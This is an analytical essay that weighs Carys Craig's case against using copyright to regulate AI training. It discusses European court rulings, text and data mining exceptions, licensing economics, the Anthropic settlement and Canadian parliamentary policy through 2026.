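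Two European courts considered the legal consequences in November 2025. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German music-rights society complained that simple prompts could make ChatGPT output the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The Munich Regional Court held that the model contained reproductions of the lyrics, even though they existed only as numerical weights, and that OpenAI was responsible for the infringing outputs. The decision was open to appeal. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the English High Court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs because its weights did not store them. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom.

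The judges had different evidence about what the weights contained, so they disagreed less about the law than these results suggest. The law firm Clifford Chance also treats whether a given training process makes copies as a question of technical fact.

Craig responds to concerns about memorisation by arguing that existing law already covers infringing outputs. That helps a novelist if a chatbot reproduces her first chapter for a customer, but it does not deal with the copy that made the output possible. If the weights contain the chapter, a company that offers them for download is distributing it before anyone types a prompt. Printing pirated paperbacks is infringement even if they sit unsold in a warehouse, so it would not be enough for Craig to reply that a chapter in the weights reaches nobody until someone extracts it.

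### An exception or a clarification

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for TDM. Article 3 allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions to mine works for scientific research. Article 4 allows anyone to mine works they can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved the right to prevent it. For online content, the owner can reserve this right by "machine-readable means" (Margoni and Kretschmer 2021). The ferry novel's publisher could therefore use a notice on its website to stop an AI company from mining the novel, but not a university doing scientific research.

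Craig objects that by adopting these exceptions, the EU's legislators confirmed that copyright controls mining and, by implication, AI training. An exception implies that anyone relying on it would otherwise have needed permission, so a developer who fails to meet one of its conditions infringes unless another exception applies. In *GEMA*, for instance, the Munich judges accepted that the German version of Article 4 could cover copies made to assemble a training set, but held that it did not cover memorised lyrics, because storing those went beyond analysis.

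Bonadio (2026) argues in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* that the exception in Article 4 still authorises training, even if it involves temporary copies, unless a valid opt-out applies. Few courts have tested this. A witness told the UK Parliament that the EU's Court of Justice was unlikely to rule on a case referred from Hungary before late 2026 or 2027.

Craig asked the committee to recommend that Canada amend its law to confirm that text and data mining (TDM) "for informational analysis does not constitute infringement". At the same hearing, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, suggested a TDM "exception" like those in other countries. The two proposals might permit the same training, but Craig's would avoid conceding that copyright owners had a right to control it. She said a 2019 parliamentary review had recommended her amendment. However,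 the review proposed an amendment to "facilitate" the use of works for informational analysis, and Craig called that proposal an exception in *The AI-Copyright Trap*.

Her wording may not achieve what she wants. Section 29 of the *Copyright Act* already provides that fair dealing for research "does not infringe copyright", yet lawyers still commonly call fair dealing an exception. To establish that mining never needed permission, Parliament would have to provide that copying for analysis is not a reproduction under section 3. Even then, a judge could agree that the developer was free to analyse the ferry novel and still find that a model that could output its first chapter contained an unauthorised copy.

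## Why Craig opposes using copyright to regulate AI

Craig thinks it would be a mistake for Parliament to change copyright law to protect writers and artists, even if current law lets developers train freely. Her article *The AI-Copyright Trap* defines the trap as the mistaken conviction that copyright is the best tool for supporting human creators and culture. She wrote it mainly for critics of AI, including some whose work she admires.

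Craig gives three reasons for calling the use of copyright to regulate AI a trap. Stronger copyright would satisfy a small group of powerful companies, which therefore have an interest in setting and maintaining the trap. It would harm the more vulnerable people it attracts, such as illustrators who hope it will save their jobs. And a country that entered the trap would find it practically impossible to escape.

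Craig gives little argument for the claim that expanding copyright is practically impossible to reverse, and Canadian history offers mixed evidence. At the end of 2022 Canada extended copyright from fifty to seventy years after the author's death because a trade agreement with the United States and Mexico required it. Parliament cannot shorten the term without breaking that agreement. But in 2012 Parliament widened fair dealing to cover education, parody and satire. A duty to license training data would probably be hard to repeal once publishers relied on the income, but "practically impossible" is too strong.

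### Three routes into the trap

Craig calls the assumption that somebody must own anything valuable "if value, then right". On this view, a developer who profits from a novel without permission has taken something from the novelist. Craig quotes the legal scholar Wendy Gordon's reply that "a culture could not exist if all free riding were prohibited within it".

She traces the assumption partly to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who argued that people own their labour and so come to own the unowned things they mix it with, such as a field they clear. By analogy, the Halifax novelist owns whatever her effort produced. Craig objects that this turns a limited set of statutory rights into complete control. It gives the novelist a claim to her style and to the facts she spent four years finding, and it makes fair dealing look like trespass. Locke did require people to leave "enough,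 and as good" for others, which a careful Lockean could use to defend the public domain. Craig's criticism is most effective against the looser version common in public debate, which treats training as simply theft.

The Canadian writer Drew Hayden Taylor told the CBC that the use of his books was "literally taking the milk out of my cereal bowl". Craig replies that nobody has deprived him of his books, which he and his readers can still enjoy. However, Taylor was talking about his royalties, which he loses when a reader buys machine-made stories instead of his. Craig accepts that AI may harm writers in this way, but she thinks the word "theft" misdescribes the harm and so suggests the wrong remedy.

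The second route is the belief that copying is wrong in itself. Copyright has always let people copy ideas, facts and styles, because learning and new work depend on such copying. Almost every digital use of a work also involves copying in the background. Craig quotes Aaron Perzanowski and Jason Schultz, who compare tracking each digital copy to demanding that fish track particular drops of water. This argument addresses objections to copying itself. Many critics object instead to who profits from the copying, and they could accept the whole argument.

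The third route is the belief that stronger copyright pays struggling artists. If the novelist has assigned her copyright to her publisher, an AI company that needs a licence will pay the publisher, and her contract will determine whether she receives any of the money. Craig argues that established companies have invoked the starving artist with each major new technology since the printing press, while taking ownership of artists' work and most of the royalties. She cites the writer Cory Doctorow's point that decades of copyright expansion have not made creators better off, and that unions have done more for them. Although this history shows that copyright has not been enough, it doesn't show that writers would have earned as much without it, and a novelist who lives on royalties has good reason to doubt that.

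### Consent, credit and compensation

Many critics of AI want developers to get creators' consent, credit them and compensate them, a demand known as the 3Cs. In autumn 2025, five leaders of Canada's creative industries told a parliamentary committee that AI companies were exploiting creative work without doing any of the three, according to University Affairs' *Leaders from the creative industries urge Parliament to act*.

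Craig traces the slogan to the Cultural Intellectual Property Rights Initiative, which devised it for the fashion and textile industry. The initiative drew on the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on sharing the benefits of genetic resources, and wanted companies to respect the traditional knowledge and designs of Indigenous peoples and local communities. These communities have preserved their designs for generations, often under colonial rule. Craig is uneasy about extending the same entitlement to everyone who has posted a photograph online. Her unease is understandable, but a principle devised for one group can be right for another, so her practical objections matter more than the slogan's origin.

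The first release of the image generator Stable Diffusion required 2.3 billion images, and tracing the owner of even one can be difficult. Giving credit would mean identifying the creators too, and each name would be one of billions on a list, with no visible connection to any output. Craig finds the demand so implausible that she suspects its purpose is to obstruct AI. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the ethics of AI, rejects scale as an excuse, arguing that a restaurant cannot serve food without knowing what is in it. Craig finds this "quite compelling" but answers that ingredient lists protect diners, whereas credit would protect the suppliers. She adds that publishing the names could harm the privacy of people who only posted on Reddit or Flickr.

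Disclosure could be useful even without crediting everyone. *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (Geist, 2026) recommends a law requiring transparency about the works in training data. Geist had told the industry committee that creators need this information if they want to ask for their works to be removed. Under such a law, a novelist could check whether a developer had used her book, which would be more useful to her than a credit.

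### How much would creators receive?

Suppose developers paid $1 billion a year into a pool, and a collecting society divided it equally among those 2.3 billion images. Each image would earn about 43 cents a year before costs. An illustrator with 500 images in the collection would receive about $217 a year, if the society could locate her. This supports Craig's prediction that licensing would make little difference to most artists, while an organisation that kept even a small percentage of the pool could earn a large sum.

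The payments are small because the pool covers so many works. Anthropic's settlement with authors and publishers, which received final approval in July 2026 according to The Rio Times, divided $1.5 billion among roughly 480,000 pirated books, or about $3,000 a book before lawyers' fees. For trade and university press books, the default was an equal split between author and publisher, so a novelist could receive well over $1,000 for one title, much more than Craig's argument would suggest.

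The settlement is an imperfect test of what licensing would pay. Judge Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use, so Anthropic was paying for having downloaded and kept pirated copies. American law allows damages of at least $750 for each infringed work without proof of loss, and much more if the infringement was wilful. Anthropic therefore settled to avoid a potentially ruinous verdict, and the amount it paid is a poor guide to the market value of training data. The settlement also excluded books not registered with the US Copyright Office in time, and it gave Anthropic no licence for future training. Still, it is awkward for Craig, because her view of training would have left the writers with a much weaker claim to payment.

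York University's profile of Craig describes voluntary licensing deals for AI training as lucrative for technology companies and publishers but closed to smaller players. Amazon's 2025 deal to license journalism from the *New York Times* fits that description. Amazon reportedly pays $20 million to $25 million a year, and a freelance contributor's share depends on her contract with the newspaper. A HarperCollins deal fits it less well. In late 2024 the publisher offered some authors $2,500 a title for a three-year training licence, half of what the AI company would pay, and let them refuse. An author can earn a useful sum when her publisher has to ask for her agreement, though few illustrators or bloggers have a publisher to negotiate for them.

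### Who could afford to train a model?

Craig told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that a licensing requirement would amount to a "pay-to-play system" under private control, in which very rich companies could buy the data they needed but university researchers, non-profits and small companies could not. She also predicted more secrecy in the AI industry, less diverse and more biased systems, and the loss of AI development to other countries.

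Craig's prediction that licence fees would concentrate the AI industry is persuasive, since few start-ups could pay anything close to $1.5 billion for data. But a few large companies already lead the industry after years of training mostly without licences, partly because computing power is so expensive, so the fees would worsen concentration that already exists.

How much harm a licensing requirement would do depends on the kind of licence. Craig used the phrase "compulsory licensing" for a scheme in which owners could opt in or out. In copyright law, the term usually means that an owner cannot refuse a licence and that a public body sets the price. Parliament could answer much of Craig's objection by tying that price to a developer's revenue and exempting universities.

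Craig expects bias because developers would train on whatever large publishers and platforms had to sell, and would leave out writing from poorer or less powerful communities. Amanda Levendowski, an American law professor, made a related argument in 2018, when she proposed fair use as a way to give developers better data. Freely collected data is biased too, but a developer with access to more of it has a better chance of correcting the imbalance. Craig's prediction about secrecy is weaker, because developers already have reason to hide their sources from people who might sue them, and a licensing law could require disclosure.

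### The case for using copyright anyway

Craig's opponents include scholars who share many of her concerns. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, describes it as an industry that extracts minerals, labour and data. She and Schultz argue that technology companies now use copyright law to exploit all the creative work available online, and they ask what consent, credit or compensation creators should expect. Craig replies that people can sell anything they can own, so if data becomes property, the companies with the most money will control it. This is a serious danger for creators who must accept whatever contract a publisher or platform offers, although a legislature could give them a right they cannot sign away.

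Gebru and her co-authors, in *AI Art and its Impact on Artists* (2023), agree with Craig that art is communication and that an image generator is not an artist. But they also describe lost jobs and the distress of artists who find that companies have used their work without consent. They want regulation to stop companies from training image generators on people's work without permission. Craig answers that copyright's limits restrain corporate power and that removing them would strengthen the largest copyright owners. She is surely right about style, because a rule that let an illustrator own her style would also let a film studio own one. But a rule requiring consent for training would not have to protect style, and Parliament could put it in a different law from the *Copyright Act*.

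Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun propose a right to opt out combined with compensation. They report that many artists and activists see copyright as "one of the few tools left to demand accountability" from technology companies. They suggest that if copyright discouraged developers from imitating novels and music, the developers might turn to medicine, agriculture or logistics. Craig points out that copyright also automatically protects a doctor's photograph of a wound, so the same rules could obstruct medical research. She also criticises them for not saying whether authors or copyright owners should have the right to opt out, because that decides who benefits. Parliament could limit the rule to commercial systems that generate text, images or music, but it would still have to decide who holds the right.

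Levendowski makes the most practical case for using copyright to regulate AI. She calls copyright "a really robust hammer" and wants judges deciding fair use to weigh a technology's public harms as well as its benefits. Copyright already exists, and courts can enforce it with damages and injunctions. Craig calls copyright "a false friend". The Anthropic settlement supports Levendowski's view, since it is hard to name a privacy, labour or competition case that has got writers as much money from an AI company. But in Canada, the news publishers suing OpenAI spent a year just establishing that an Ontario court could hear most of their case. Like Craig's alternatives, a new consent requirement would need legislation.

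Letting developers train AI on works without paying for them enriches large companies too. In 2018 the publisher Brush Education told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nothing justified turning authors and publishers into "unpaid suppliers to technology developers". Craig would deal with excessive profits and corporate power through tax and competition law. She would also deny copyright in AI output, but a company can sell chatbot subscriptions without owning the chatbot's output. If Parliament adopted Craig's position on training and none of her other proposals, developers would benefit at once and creators would get nothing in exchange.

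### Other laws and direct payment

Craig proposes a specific law or policy for each problem. She suggests privacy law for privacy harms, competition law for corporate power, and tax law for inequality. For creators, she recommends stronger labour law, better arts funding and a universal basic income. She also wants better protection for traditional knowledge, which the 3Cs were originally meant to protect.

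One objection is that creators could wait a long time for these alternatives. Basic income would be especially hard to win because it means rebuilding much of the welfare system. Labour action can be quicker. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on studios' use of AI in 2023 after striking for about five months. But most novelists and illustrators are self-employed and have no single employer to strike against.

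A middle course would allow training without consent but require developers to pay creators directly. Craig cites *The Forgotten Creator* (2024), in which Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia argue for a statutory right to remuneration for machine learning. Canada already has two limited models. The *Copyright Act* entitles performers and record companies to payment when someone broadcasts their recordings, and gives half of that money to the performers. It also places a levy on blank audio media to pay for private copying.

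Applied to AI, a levy could take a percentage of developers' revenue. No copyright owner could block a small developer, and creators would not depend on their publishers to pass the money on if the law stopped creators from signing away their right to it. But the levy would not increase the 43 cents, and collecting societies would still have to find the creators. Craig could also object that granting such a right would mean accepting that creators are owed something for training. Parliament could avoid these problems by treating the levy as a tax and spending it on grants for new work. This would closely resemble the arts funding she already supports, and it seems a better compromise than millions of tiny payments.

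### Canadian policy since 2019

In 2019, a parliamentary committee recommended that Canada make it easier to use works for informational analysis, and very few witnesses opposed the idea. The government did not act on the recommendation and instead consulted the public in 2021. Technology companies and many scholars supported an exception for text and data mining, while the creative industries opposed it because they wanted payment. In a further consultation in 2023, the government asked "what level of remuneration would be appropriate", and Craig complained that it had not first asked whether any was due. She also noticed that the government's description of the balance between AI developers and the creative industries did not mention users' rights or the public domain.

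On 23 March 2026, Craig asked the industry committee to keep copyright separate from AI regulation, to let developers train AI models, and to continue refusing copyright to AI-generated works. When an MP asked about small businesses, she recommended open "data commons" they could use to build their own tools. Geist, who appeared the same day, said copyright reform for language models was premature because the rules were still developing through the courts and the market.

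The following month, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage came to nearly the opposite conclusion. *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on the Creative Industries* (2026) recommended that developers disclose their training data and obtain creators' consent before using their work. The committee had finished hearing witnesses in November 2025, so it was not responding to Craig's testimony. It did agree with her in recommending continued arts funding and in asking the government to regulate AI's harmful outcomes and "not the technology itself".

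The government has chosen neither position. It published a national AI strategy in June 2026 whose fifty pages never use the word "copyright", although the minister responsible had promised to address the subject (Global News, *Canada’s AI strategy doesn’t mention copyright. Ottawa says ‘stay tuned’*, 2026). News and cultural groups then asked the government to rule out any exception for AI training (Karadeglija, *News, cultural groups want clarity on copyright after Ottawa releases AI strategy*, 2026).

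The industry committee held its last meeting on AI on 16 June and planned to report in the autumn (Giuliani, 2026). No report appears to have followed by early December. On 19 November the government named a twelve-member council to advise it on AI and culture. Its members include the head of Music Publishers Canada and Jeremy de Beer of the University of Ottawa, but not Craig (Canadian Heritage, *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council*, 2026). By 1 December, MPs were considering a new standing committee on AI (Legree, *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda*, 2026). Parliament still had not enacted the consent requirement the heritage committee wanted or the amendment Craig proposed.
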